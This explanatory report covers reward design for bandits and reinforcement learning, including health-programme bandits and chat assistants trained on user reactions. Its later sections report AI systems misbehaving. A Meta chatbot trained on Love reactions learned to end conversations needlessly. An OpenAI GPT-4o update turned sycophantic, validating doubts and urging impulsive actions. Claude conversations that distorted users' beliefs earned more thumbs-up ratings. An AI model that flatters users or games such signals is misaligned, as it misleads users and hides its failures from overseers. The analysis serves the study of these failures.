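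### A reward that arrives more often

Two rewards can lead a bandit to the same best policy at different speeds. In a simulation, Lee and colleagues compared a reward that the bandit observed after every message with one that it observed after only 10% of messages. When the bandit trained on the whole dataset at once, both rewards led to the best policy, and their estimated values were tied. When it learned step by step, it performed much better in the early stages with the more frequent reward.

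The batch estimate can't detect this difference because it measures only what the bandit would have learned by the end. A live system sends messages while it learns, and users get worse messages until it has learned enough. If it needs 20,000 observed rewards and sends 10,000 messages a day, that would take two days with the frequent reward and twenty with the rare one.

To measure learning speed offline, the analyst can replay a log in which the system chose messages at random. The bandit goes through the records in order and picks a message for each. If its pick matches the message in the log, it learns from the recorded reward. Otherwise, it skips the record. With five messages, about a fifth of the records match.

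Lee and colleagues repeated the comparison with simulated data from the Open Bandit Pipeline, a public toolkit for off-policy evaluation. Random choice had a value of 0.641 and the best policy 0.768. After 18,000 rounds, the bandit with the frequent reward had reached 0.737, about three quarters of the way from random to best, while the bandit with the rare reward had reached 0.690, less than 40% of the way. On the forest data too, the bandit whose reward arrived every time led at every stage. On the marketplace data, the bandit with the denser reward seemed to learn faster in replay, but the intervals overlapped.

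If 90% of users have a reward of zero, the bandit can still learn from them, whereas it learns nothing from users whose reward is missing. Still, a very rare event is harder to learn from. By the usual rule of thumb for A/B tests, detecting a rise from 1% to 1.1% takes about 158,000 people per message, while detecting a rise from 3% to 3.3% takes about 52,000. The more common event's advantage depends on the messages changing both rates by the same proportion. If every user opened the app regardless of the message, the bandit would learn nothing from a reward for opening it, even though every user would produce that reward.

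Some operators check learnability by testing whether the average reward differs between messages. This test can reject a good reward. In the simulation where each of five groups had its own best message, every message converted about 20% of users overall, and the test found no difference (p = 0.75). Matching messages to groups would have doubled the conversion rate. At the marketplace, Lee and colleagues also found no difference when they applied the test to an aligned reward, but a more flexible model detected one.

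A reward that the bandit learns from quickly can still be the wrong one. If the marketplace had considered only speed, a same-day signal would have looked attractive, and a denser version of it would have taught the bandit to send the worst messages sooner. The alignment check therefore comes first. The replay is only a rough guide to the live system because it follows one path through one log. Lee and colleagues trust it for the order of the rewards and the shape of the early learning curve, but not for exact sizes.

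### Narrow intervals around wrong answers

Off-policy estimates usually come with a 95% interval, and a narrow interval looks like a precise answer. Lee and colleagues show that the narrowest one can be the least reliable. They compared several estimators on data where they knew the true value:

| Data | True value | Interval from a model's predictions alone |
|---|---|---|
| Forest cover | 0.729 | 0.679 to 0.688 |
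| Clicks at ZOZOTOWN, a fashion shop | 0.00420 | 0.00438 to 0.00474 |

On both datasets, the model alone gave a much narrower interval than methods that weight by propensity, but only the wider intervals included the true value. The model's interval measures how much the average prediction would change with a different sample of users. If the model makes the same mistake in every sample, the interval can be narrow and still miss the true value. More data doesn't fix this. In the toolkit's simulated data, the error stayed near 0.10 as the sample grew from 500 to 50,000, while the interval was only about 0.017 wide.

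The ZOZOTOWN result is weaker than it looks because the "true" click rate comes from a public sample of roughly 10,000 impressions, which would mean about 42 clicks. The model's answer falls well within that rate's 95% interval of about 0.0029 to 0.0055. The forest data are better evidence because every plot has a known right answer.

Valid confidence intervals are often too wide to be very useful. At ZOZOTOWN, the weighted methods gave intervals about 0.008 wide, nearly twice the click rate. The marketplace faced a similar limit. With five messages sent at random, only about a fifth of the log matches any new policy. Suppose the log has 50,000 users and 2% of them convert. A new policy would match about 10,000 users and 200 conversions, and the 95% interval would extend about 14% of the estimate on either side, too wide to detect a 5% improvement.

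Lee and colleagues resampled the marketplace data and used the middle 95% of the estimates as the interval for each candidate reward. The intervals all overlapped, but this doesn't show that the rewards were equally good. Even if an interval had excluded zero, the gain would have applied only to the users, season and messages in that log. A valid interval also can't reveal misalignment if it describes the proxy.

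### How many days?

Lee and colleagues estimate the length of a live test by adding up three periods:

time ≈ reward delay + (updates needed / updates per day) + time for the goal outcome to mature

Suppose the reward takes a day to arrive, the bandit needs 100,000 updates and gets 10,000 a day, and the goal is conversion within 30 days. The test takes 1 + 10 + 30 = 41 days. Doubling the traffic shortens it to 36 days, but more traffic can't bring it below 31. If the operator trained the bandit on 30-day conversion instead, the test would take 30 + 10 + 30 = 70 days, and the bandit would learn nothing for the first 30.

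In a simulation, delays of 0, 7 and 14 days shifted the learning curve by about as many days. With the 14-day delay, the bandit still hadn't settled after 60 days.

A system can also handle delay by training on conversions and correcting for those that haven't arrived yet. *Stochastic Bandit Models for Delayed Conversions* (Vernade, Cappé and Perchet, 2017) studies bandits that know the distribution of conversion delays in advance. If 20% of conversions usually arrive within a day, ten conversions on the first day suggest about 50 in the end. This avoids a separate proxy, but if the delay differs between messages, a single correction favours messages whose conversions arrive quickly, much as a fixed reward wait could in Personalizer.

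Having enough time for a test doesn't make a gain likely. The calculation also assumes that the proxy's relationship with conversion stays the same throughout. Lee and colleagues suggest repeating the alignment check after launch, though they call this a coarse safeguard.

### The second deployment

After this analysis, the team ran a new test using the reward that had done best in the checks. The bandit again chose among five messages by upper-confidence-bound selection, except for 10% of messages, which were chosen at random. The team replayed the candidate rewards on that 10%.

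The same-day reward again looked misaligned. A bandit optimising it would have confidently promoted messages that ranked in the middle or at the bottom for 25-day conversion. The first analysis had predicted this reversal before the data came in, which counts in its favour. But the messages were nearly tied on 25-day conversion, so their order was partly luck. Lee and colleagues treat the result as support for the general pattern and don't rely on its size.

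A prediction about reward density also held. Including sessions in the reward roughly tripled the share of users with a nonzero reward and led to the same policy.

The messages did differ in one segment of users, where the bandit's choices beat random assignment by 43% (z-score 3.11). If that score is the gain divided by its standard error, the 95% interval runs from about 16% to 70%. Chance alone would rarely produce such a score in a single planned comparison, but this was an exploratory result in one subgroup, and the messages' apparent differences there may partly be luck. Because the comparison is with random assignment, the gain could also, by the authors' own argument, come from avoiding a bad message instead of matching messages to people.

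The test found no effect across the whole business. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the messages. Most conversions came from a segment in which the best and worst messages differed no more than five identical messages would by chance. No reward can help a bandit choose between messages that work equally well. A reversed reward would also have done little harm in that segment, so the null result is not evidence for or against the checks.

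The team never ran the direct test, which would assign users at random to two bandits, one trained on the same-day reward and the other on the reward the checks favoured, and compare conversions after 30 days. Lee and colleagues call this the natural next experiment. It would need messages that differ from one another. If the favoured reward raised conversion from 2% to 2.1%, detecting the increase would take about 314,000 users in each group by the usual rule of thumb, plus those each bandit needs for learning.

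## Two health programmes: brushing reminders and calls to mothers

A reminder to brush your teeth may work tonight but make next week's reminders less effective, because people stop noticing prompts that come too often. A one-step learner misses these later effects, and this is one of the three sources of proxy error described in the first section. Two health programmes dealt with this problem differently. Oralytics, an American dental app, kept a one-step bandit but penalised it for prompting too much. ARMMAN, an Indian nonprofit that sends health messages to mothers, used a learner that plans several weeks ahead.

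### A cost for prompting too often

Oralytics combines a phone app with an electric toothbrush whose sensors record brushing. Twice a day, an hour before the participant usually brushes, a bandit decides whether to send a prompt. Each person takes part for 70 days, or 140 decisions.

Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Design For An Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care*, define the goal as total brushing quality over the whole period. The quality of one session is

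Q = min(B − P, 180),

where B is the number of seconds spent brushing and P the number spent pressing too hard. Dentists recommend 120 seconds, and the cap at 180 keeps the system from encouraging people to brush for too long.

Trella and colleagues assume that a prompt can't make the next session worse. A bandit rewarded with Q alone would therefore have little reason ever to hold one back. An algorithm that modelled how each prompt changes a person's later responses would avoid this, but it would have to learn many more parameters from very noisy data. The team kept the bandit and changed its reward to

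R = Q − C.

The cost C is zero when the bandit sends nothing. When it sends a prompt, the cost depends on the person's past week:

| Share of recent decisions with a prompt | Recent brushing quality up to 111 | Recent brushing quality above 111 |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 50–80% | 0 | ξ₁ |
| Over 80% | ξ₂ | ξ₁ + ξ₂ |

The extra penalty for good brushers is based on a belief that prompts annoy them sooner. Both measures are weighted averages over the last 14 decision times, with weights falling from 11% for the most recent to 4% for the oldest. Someone prompted only at the last seven decision times therefore has a share of 63%, compared with 37% for someone prompted only at the seven before that.

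A participant with a recent quality of 115 and a prompt share of 63% might score 112 tonight without a prompt and 120 with one. If the reward is Q alone, prompting her is better by 8. With ξ₁ at 100, the team's provisional value, the reward for prompting drops to 120 − 100 = 20, so sending nothing is better by 92. If her prompt share were 37%, nothing would be subtracted and prompting would again be better.

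Ideally, the penalty would equal the brushing time lost later because of tonight's prompt. If tonight's prompt halved the effect of her next seven prompts, from 8 seconds each to 4, she would lose 28 seconds, and a penalty of 28 would be enough to stop it. A penalty of 100 comes close to a ban, but she may still get a prompt because the bandit uses Thompson sampling and keeps the probability of sending one above a fixed minimum.

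### Choosing the cost in simulation

To set ξ₁ and ξ₂, Trella and colleagues built a simulation from the brushing records of 13 people. Those records came from a study that sent no messages, so the team had to invent the effects of prompts. Each simulated person started with a randomly drawn response to prompts. Whenever recent prompts passed the thresholds in the table, that response shrank to 80%, 50% or 0% of its size for a week, depending on the version of the simulation.

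For each version, the team tried a grid of values for ξ₁ and ξ₂ and ran 100 simulations of 72 participants for each pair. They judged each pair by brushing quality, without subtracting the cost, for both the average participant and the 25th percentile.

Having no cost did worst in every version. The best costs were larger when the loss of response was stronger. Setting ξ₁ to zero was best when the loss was mild. It was also best for the 25th percentile, because poor brushers rarely reach a quality of 111. The team set both costs to 100 as a compromise and planned to review them when more data came in.

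However, the simulated people lose interest at exactly the thresholds where the penalty begins. The simulation shows that the penalty helps if people respond as the designers assumed, but it can't show that they do. It also left out the case where people never tire of prompts, in which the penalty would only hold back useful ones.

### What did the trial find?

The main trial ran from September 2023 to July 2024 with 79 patients of dental clinics in Los Angeles. *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) analyses the 72 patients whose data the system saved correctly. The paper tests whether the bandit had learned when prompts help. For each of 16 situations, it compares the bandit's estimates with those from 500 simulated trials in which a prompt made no difference in that situation.

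The bandit learned that a prompt was worth sending in the evening to people who had averaged 28 seconds, had received few prompts and had not opened the app the day before. It learned that a prompt was not worth sending in the morning to people who had averaged 100 seconds, had received prompts 45% of the time and had opened the app. Chance alone would rarely have produced either pattern. In a third situation, the estimated benefit of a prompt rose during the trial, but it rose about as much in simulations where prompts had no benefit.

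The second pattern may partly reflect the designers' penalty term, C. *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* (Trella, Nahum-Shani and colleagues, 2024) confirms that the deployed bandit learned from Q − C. If the trial kept the 2022 thresholds, an average of 100 seconds and a prompt share of 45% are just below them. The bandit's model is linear in both measures, so penalties just above the thresholds also lower its estimates just below them.

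None of this shows that people brushed better. Every participant received Oralytics, according to *Effective Monitoring of Online Decision-Making Algorithms in Digital Intervention Implementation* (2024), so there was no comparison group. Because the bandit chose prompts partly at random, researchers can still estimate the effect of a prompt on the next session, and they planned this as the trial's main analysis. Trella and colleagues left that analysis for later, and its result remains unconfirmed. It wouldn't test the effect of the cost term, because the bandit used the same reward for all participants. Testing that would require a trial that randomly assigns people to a bandit with or without the cost term.

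The cost term also had little effect on the prompts sent to people who stopped opening the app. The phone collected a new schedule of prompts only when the participant opened the app. Otherwise it followed the old schedule, which gave every decision more than two weeks ahead a 50% chance of a prompt. Someone who had tired of the prompts could therefore keep getting them half the time. Staff checked the number of prompts per person every day against upper and lower limits, a safeguard that doesn't depend on the reward.

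### Which mothers should staff call?

ARMMAN's mMitra programme sends recorded health messages of a minute or two to pregnant women and new mothers, about 90% of whom live below the international poverty line. Roughly 22% drop out within three months. Staff phone some women to encourage them to listen, but there are far too many to call them all.

*Decisions and Deployment* (Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026) describes SAHELI, the system that picks which mothers to call. ARMMAN began using it in April 2022, and it has served more than 350,000 mothers. SAHELI is a restless bandit. Each woman is an arm, and her state can change whether or not anyone calls her. Each week it picks a limited number of women, taking into account how a call now would affect their listening in later weeks.

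A woman counts as engaged in a given week if she listens to at least one message for more than 30 seconds. The weekly reward is 1 for each engaged woman and 0 for each of the others. A model uses details a woman gives at registration, such as her age, education and income, to predict how likely she is to be engaged next week, with and without a call, given whether she is engaged this week.

In this invented example, neither woman is currently listening:

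| | Woman A | Woman B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of returning next week without a call | 5% | 20% |
| Chance of returning next week with a call | 15% | 50% |
| Chance of listening again the week after an engaged week | 95% | 60% |
| Extra engaged weeks from one call | 1.0 | 0.5 |

A one-step bandit rewarded for next week's listening would call B, because the call raises her chance of listening by 30 points and A's by only 10. But A tends to stay once she returns. On average, A listens for 1 / (1 − (0.95 − 0.05)) = 10 more weeks if she is engaged now than if she is not, and B for 1 / (1 − (0.60 − 0.20)) ≈ 1.7 more. The call therefore adds 0.10 × 10 = 1.0 weeks of listening for A and 0.30 × 1.7 ≈ 0.5 for B.

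SAHELI ranks women by their Whittle index. A woman's index is the smallest bonus that, if added to the reward for not calling her, would make not calling her as good as calling. If calls do nothing for women who are already listening and future weeks count in full, the index is 1.0 for A and 0.5 for B, so A gets the call.

The first field study included 23,003 women and lasted seven weeks, according to *Field Study in Deploying Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021). Staff made no extra calls to one group, called women chosen by the restless bandit in a second (an average of 225 a week), and called women in rotation in a third. Listening declined in the group without extra calls. Calling the women the bandit chose reduced the cumulative decline by 32% (p = 0.044), while calling in rotation reduced it by only 5% (p = 0.74). The difference between the two methods had a p-value of 0.098, so the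 evidence that the bandit chose better than a rotation is suggestive at most.

A second study, with 9,000 women, compared two ways of training the prediction model. The usual way rewards accurate predictions, but accuracy is itself a proxy, because an error matters only if it changes who gets a call. Decision-focused learning trains the model to maximise the estimated listening that results from the calls. The group without calls lost 1,765 weeks of listening relative to its starting level. With 300 calls a week for six weeks, calls chosen by the model trained for accuracy prevented 181 of those lost weeks, and calls chosen by the decision-focused model prevented 560. The gain with the decision-focused model was still only about 0.3 weeks of listening per scheduled call.

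### Did more listening lead to healthier behaviour?

ARMMAN's reward counts only listening, which is a means to better health. *Preliminary Study of the Impact of AI-Based Interventions* (Dasgupta, Hegde and colleagues, 2024) reported better understanding of health topics among mothers selected for calls, but according to the follow-up, this difference was not shown to be statistically significant.

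The follow-up, *Beyond Listenership* (Dasgupta, Gharat and colleagues, 2025), covered 34,453 women in three cohorts. The team randomly divided each cohort into two groups with similar stages of pregnancy and listening habits. The algorithm chose women to call in both groups, but staff called only those in the first. Interviewers later surveyed those who gave birth after the calls, without knowing which group each woman was in.

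| | Called group | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by the algorithm | 4,495 | 4,495 |
| Answered the staff call | 3,469 | – |
| Gave birth after the calls | 1,496 | 1,901 |
| Answered the survey | 701 | 850 |

Listening rose by 3.6% in the called group and fell by 8.5% in the comparison group. For health, the main analysis used the first two cohorts and matched women with nearly equal Whittle indices. Dasgupta and colleagues highlight three of the 22 survey items:

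| Survey item | Comparison group | Called group | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking calcium after delivery | 24.4% | 30.6% | 0.041 |
| Taking iron after delivery | 23.4% | 28.3% | 0.098 |
| Baby's weight at birth | 76.6% | 83.6% | 0.008 |

The paper calls all three improvements statistically significant, and Verma and colleagues repeat the claim. But the p-value for the iron result is above the usual threshold of 0.05. The other 19 items show no significant difference, including how many iron and calcium tablets women took during pregnancy. If the calls had no effect and the items were independent, two or more of the 22 p-values would still fall below 0.05 about 30% of the time.

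The paper interprets the birth-weight item as a measure of whether mothers knew their baby's weight, but a mother scored a point for answering 2.5 kg or more. A mother who correctly reported 2.3 kg therefore scored nothing. When mothers were asked directly whether they knew the weight, 99% in each group said yes.

In the third cohort, the two groups did not differ significantly. Dasgupta and colleagues point out that these women already listened more, and that important information recurs across messages, so extra listening may have taught them little. This is plausible, but the favourable results still come from only two of the three cohorts.

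The comparison is also flawed because the called group includes only women who answered the staff call, while the comparison group includes women who wouldn't have answered. If 30% of women who answer such calls took calcium, against 10% of those who don't, there would be a gap between the groups even if the calls had no effect. Since 77% answered, the comparison group would average about 25%, nearly 5 points below the called group. The observed gap was 6 points. Everyone in the analysis answered the survey call, which should reduce this bias, but matching on the Whittle index can't be relied on to remove the rest.

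The study is therefore weak evidence that the calls increased calcium use, and it doesn't confirm that they improved health behaviour more generally. It also can't separate the effect of listening from the effect of the call itself, since a health worker who phones a mother may also answer her questions.

The main question about the reward is whether the women whose listening rises most are also those whose health benefits most. The study didn't compare different ways of choosing which women to call, so its results don't show whether this is true. If the explanation for the third cohort is right, an extra week of listening helps a woman who has missed most of the messages more than one who has heard them, but the reward is 1 for both.

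### Chocolate and kale

Mladenov, Meshi and colleagues (2019), in *Advantage Amplification in Slowly Evolving Latent-State Environments*, model effects on later decisions with two kinds of recommendation. "Chocolate" is immediately appealing but gradually lowers a user's satisfaction with the service, while "kale" is less appealing but raises it. Expected engagement is satisfaction s, between 0 and 1, multiplied by the item's appeal. Satisfaction depends on a running score p:

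p ← βp + 1 after kale, p ← βp − 1 after chocolate, and s = 1 / (1 + e^(−τp)).

Here β sets how slowly past recommendations fade and τ how strongly they affect satisfaction. With an invented appeal of 10 for chocolate and 6 for kale, β = 0.9, τ = 0.25 and a starting satisfaction of 0.5, engagement develops as follows:

| | Always chocolate | Always kale |
|---|---|---|
| First recommendation | 5.0 | 3.0 |
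| Fourth recommendation | 3.4 | 4.0 |
| Long run | 0.8 | 5.5 |

A one-step bandit always picks chocolate, and observing the user's satisfaction, s, wouldn't change that. Engagement is 10s for chocolate and 6s for the other item, so chocolate looks better at every satisfaction level above zero. A penalty like the one in Oralytics could correct this if it exceeded chocolate's immediate advantage (at most 4 here) whenever the user had recently received a lot of chocolate.

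A learner that plans ahead can in principle find the best policy, which is to recommend kale when satisfaction is low and chocolate when it is above a certain level. In practice it may struggle, because the system can't observe satisfaction directly and one recommendation barely changes it. When Mladenov and colleagues added noise to the satisfaction signal, the learned values of the two items became almost indistinguishable at most satisfaction levels. Their remedy is to make the learner repeat its choice several times in a row so that the difference can build up.

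### When a means becomes the end

A reward can encourage a learner to consider later effects by giving credit for steps towards a goal. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, show how badly this can misdirect a learner that already plans ahead. Their example has three states, to which I have added numbers:

| State | True reward per step | What the learner can do |
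|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | Stay, or try to move on, with a 1% chance of success per step |
| Stepping stone | −1 | Stay, or move on to the goal |
| Goal | 1,000 | Return to the common state |

The best policy always moves on. A full cycle takes 102 steps on average and earns 999, or 9.8 per step. Suppose the proxy reward for the stepping stone is +10 instead of −1. Staying there then earns a proxy reward of 10 per step, while completing the cycle earns 1,010 / 102 ≈ 9.9. The learner therefore stays on the stepping stone forever, earning a true reward of −1 per step, the worst possible result.

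The error of 11 is about 1% of the reward for reaching the goal, but more than the 9.8 per step that the best policy earns. Marklund and colleagues prove that in this example, mixing even a small fixed share of a state's future value into its reward leads to the worst result if the goal is valuable enough and the common state is hard enough to leave. Such mixing can happen when a system learns rewards from people's choices. For example, someone who picks vegetables over ice cream for her health may appear to enjoy vegetables more.

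The authors expect similar failures where the learner can rarely reach the rewarding states but can often visit unrewarding states that lead to them. ARMMAN's restless bandit plans ahead and rewards listening, which is a means to better health, but it doesn't seem to fit this description. Listening to a message doesn't stop a mother from taking calcium, so the more likely fault is using calls to increase listening that adds little.

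The theorem covers only the three-state example, and the failure there depends on a learner that plans to stay where it can collect the same reward again. A one-step bandit doesn't plan ahead. In the same example, a bandit rewarded for the state each action leads to never leaves the common state under the true rewards, because moving on risks a reward of −1. With the faulty +10, it tries to move on, and from the stepping stone it continues to the goal, because 1,000 is more than 10. The bandit therefore reaches the best policy because of the same error that ruined the planner's.

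A one-step bandit can account for later effects only if its reward already includes them, as a credit for useful steps or as a penalty like the one in Oralytics. It can still learn the wrong policy if the credit or penalty is wrong. For example, if the reward for the stepping stone were more than 1,000, the one-step bandit would stay there too.

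## Chat assistants: rewarding replies that users react to

Companies often train chat assistants one reply at a time, so the training is a one-step problem like the toothbrushing prompts. The context is the prompt and any earlier conversation, the arm is the reply, and the reward is a score for the whole reply. Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the reply doesn't determine the next prompt in the standard set-up, so researchers sometimes call this a bandit problem.

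### Where the likeness ends

A chat assistant has far more arms than Comcast's three, because each possible reply is an arm. A reply of 50 word pieces from a vocabulary of 100,000 has 10²⁵⁰ possible versions, so no system can keep a separate reward estimate for each. *One Framework to Rule Them All* (2025) notes that earlier work on machine translation faced the same problem, with each whole translated sentence as one arm. In a chat assistant, the language model is the policy. It generates replies partly at random, and training makes high-scoring ones more likely.

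Few users react to a reply, so the reward usually comes from a second model that predicts people's judgments. It often learns from annotators who compare two replies to the same prompt. In the Bradley–Terry model, which *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) uses, the chance that people prefer reply 1 to reply 2 is

1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)),

where r₁ and r₂ are the two rewards. A lead of 1 point means a 73% chance. If a prompt makes people like every reply more, the effect cancels out, as h(x) did in the first section. A thumbs-up lacks this protection because it comes without a second reply to compare.

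Most methods also subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

E[r(x, y)] − β × KL(π, π₀)

Here y is the reply, π₀ is the starting model and KL measures how far the new probabilities are from the old ones. The best policy multiplies each reply's starting probability by e^(r/β), then rescales the results so they add up to 1. Suppose the starting model flatters the user in 10% of its replies to some prompt, and the reward model wrongly gives flattery an extra point. The share of flattering replies rises to 23% with β at 1, 86% with β at 0.25 and 100% with no penalty. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that without such a penalty, training can collapse onto a narrow set of replies that exploit the reward model's errors. With the penalty, the best policy depends on the size of those errors, whereas in an ordinary bandit it depends only on the order of the arms.

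Finally, companies often train chat models in batches. They collect data, train a new version and release it, and that version does not learn from its users until the next round of training.

### Training on Love reactions

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained its Meta AI chatbot on Love reactions, the heart emojis that users can leave by pressing and holding a reply. Users leave them on about 0.1% of replies.

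The team wanted a signal that was common enough to train on, clearly positive or negative, and correlated with long-term satisfaction. To test the last criterion, they looked at which new users were still active 8 to 14 days after their first day. A first-day Love share 10 percentage points higher was associated with 8% higher odds of returning. The same increase in thumbs-up share was associated with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs-down share with 7% lower odds. If 40% of users normally return, 8% higher odds would mean that about 42% do.

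To predict Love reactions, the team trained a small version of Llama 3, Meta's language model, on a million replies. At the natural rate, only about 1,000 of these would have had a Love reaction, so the team raised the share to 10%. The model's input was up to ten turns of conversation, the latest prompt and the reply.

When the team tested it on later conversations, a random reply with a Love reaction outscored a random one without it 85% of the time. Some of that accuracy may come from recognising the kinds of conversation in which people leave Love reactions, which doesn't help to choose between two replies to the same prompt. In a more convincing test of ten versions of the assistant, the average score on a fixed set of 10,000 prompts had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in Love reactions in A/B tests. But none of those versions had trained on the score, so they hadn't learned to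 exploit its errors.

The reward model had two known faults. It gave low scores to some refusals that were appropriate, and it was poor at telling true answers from false ones. Han and colleagues therefore combined it with two reward models trained on annotators' judgments, one for helpfulness (weight 0.7) and one for safety (weight 0.3). They trained three versions of the assistant that differed only in the weight on Love:

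| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on Love | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Predicted Love score | 0.0221 | 0.0260 | 0.0293 |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| False refusals | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Love reactions in the live test | – | +9.7% | +28% |

Han and colleagues report that helpfulness fell by 4% for the moderate version and 16% for the aggressive one, but these percentages mean little because the helpfulness score has no natural zero. If the aggressive version scored 0.25 lower than the baseline on every prompt, annotators would prefer the baseline's reply 56% of the time under the Bradley–Terry formula. The same calculation gives 52% for the moderate version.

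Each version answered at least a million prompts in the live test. The 95% intervals run from about +1% to +19% for the moderate version and from +19% to +37% for the aggressive one. These intervals are probably too narrow because they treat every prompt as independent, although Meta assigned whole users to a version and one user can leave many hearts. With wider intervals, the moderate version's gain may not be distinguishable from zero.

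### Learning to say goodbye

Both Love-trained versions sounded more cheerful, and Love reactions rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. Both versions also tended to close the conversation. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.0% in the moderate version and 2.8% in the aggressive one, and replies from both versions included about half as many follow-up questions. When a user typed gibberish, the aggressive version sometimes replied with a goodbye turn after turn.

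People often leave a heart when they end a pleasant conversation, and in the training data a message with "bye" was twice as likely as average to get one. This was probably largely because the user was leaving, but the reward model also scored messages higher for containing the word.

The one-step reward made the problem worse. Suppose a farewell has a 0.2% chance of a Love reaction and a follow-up question has a 0.1% chance, but the question is followed by four more replies with a 0.1% chance each. The question leads to 0.5 reactions per 100 conversations and the farewell to 0.2, but training on single replies still favours the farewell.

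This loss could have gone unnoticed because the live measure was Love reactions divided by prompts. Suppose users leave 100 Love reactions in 100,000 prompts under one version, and 100 in 90,000 under another that ends conversations sooner. The second version's rate is 11% higher, even though it received the same number of Love reactions. Han and colleagues don't report how many prompts each user sent.

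The word "bye" accounts for little of the 28% gain. If messages containing it earn twice the usual rate, raising their share from 0.72% to 2.8% increases the overall rate by only about 2%. The cheerful tone and other ways of closing a conversation presumably explain more but are harder to count.

The team limited the problem by trying several weights and considered the moderate version a healthy balance. They also suggest rewarding Love only when the helpfulness score is high. Each reward had its own set of prompts, so a needless goodbye on a Love prompt apparently did not reduce the helpfulness reward.

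### Do Love reactions make people stay?

Han and colleagues say the correlation between Love reactions and retention justifies training on the reactions. But this correlation is across users, and it can differ from the effect across arms, as it did with the marketplace's messages. Someone looking for a companion may leave more hearts and return more often whichever replies they get. The team adjusted for factors including how many prompts users sent and how many images they requested on the first day, but these don't fully show why a person came.

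Even if the whole correlation were causal, the gain would be tiny. The 8% figure is for a rise of 10 percentage points, but the aggressive version raised the Love share by only 0.028 points, from 0.1% to 0.128%. That would raise the odds of returning by about 0.02%. With 40% of users returning, the return rate would rise by 0.005 percentage points. By the usual rule of thumb for sample size, an A/B test would need more than a billion users per group to detect this.

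Harm from pushing people out of conversations could be much larger. A test with about 154,000 users in each group could detect a fall in retention from 40% to 39.5%. Meta assigned users at random, so it could have compared how many returned under each version, but the paper reports no such result. The ten earlier A/B tests could also have shown whether the versions that earned more Love reactions retained more users.

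### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, because it flattered users. OpenAI's second account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), says the update also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. A model's tendency to please users at the expense of honest answers is usually called "sycophancy".

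OpenAI trains ChatGPT on a weighted set of reward signals. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, along with changes to memory and fresher training data. As with the weights in ShareChat's feed, a large enough weight on the thumbs signal can give a flattering reply the highest total reward, even if the main reward is still higher for an honest one.

Before launch, offline evaluations found no serious problem, and the small group of users in an A/B test seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch evaluation for sycophancy and decided to trust the users' response. It later called this the wrong decision.

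The A/B test was a weak check on the new reward because both measured much the same thing. OpenAI's A/B tests track thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. If people give flattering replies a thumbs-up, a model that has learned to flatter will also get good ratings in the test.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

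OpenAI reports the added signal, the model's behaviour and the test results as facts about its own system, but its explanation of the cause is less certain. In its first post, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In its longer second post, it gave an "early assessment" that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, may have combined to cause the problem. It believes that together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback likely amplified the shift. It saw memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect.

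Neither post compares otherwise identical models with and without the thumbs signal, as Meta did with Love. The first post also says OpenAI already used thumbs data to shape its models, so the signal's new form or weight may have mattered more than the data themselves.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the A/B results look good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing, to let volunteers try some models early, and to change how it uses feedback to favour long-term satisfaction. It did not promise in either post to stop training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data.

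### What thumbs ratings miss

Data from Anthropic's assistant, Claude, support OpenAI's suspicion about thumbs ratings. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used a classifier to flag conversations that could distort a user's beliefs or values, or lead them to act against those values. For example, the assistant might confirm a user's belief that they are being persecuted. In a sample of over 500,000 rated interactions, the flagged ones had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

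Ratings were also above average where users seemed to have adopted a false belief, but well below average where there were signs that users had acted on the assistant's advice or judgment, often with regret. Thumbs ratings may therefore reflect harm mainly when the user has noticed it. This is again not a comparison across arms, because the ratings cover whole conversations and we don't know how the same users would have rated a different reply.

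Sharma and colleagues came closer to one with a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 prompts designed to tempt an assistant into such behaviour, generated 32 replies to each, and used the preference model to pick the best from samples of increasing size. The share of problematic replies hardly changed as the samples grew, so a reward based on broader judgments neither encouraged the behaviour much nor removed it.

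### Using reactions more cautiously

A later Meta team decided against training directly on user reactions. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) worked on AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. They trained models to predict whether a user would give a thumbs-up and whether the user would write again within ten minutes, and found several biases. Users rarely rate a clarifying question but do rate the final answer, so the thumbs-up model favoured long answers over questions. Users also tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a chat, when flattery and good wishes are common. The models' predictions sometimes reflected a user's earlier mood instead of the latest reply.

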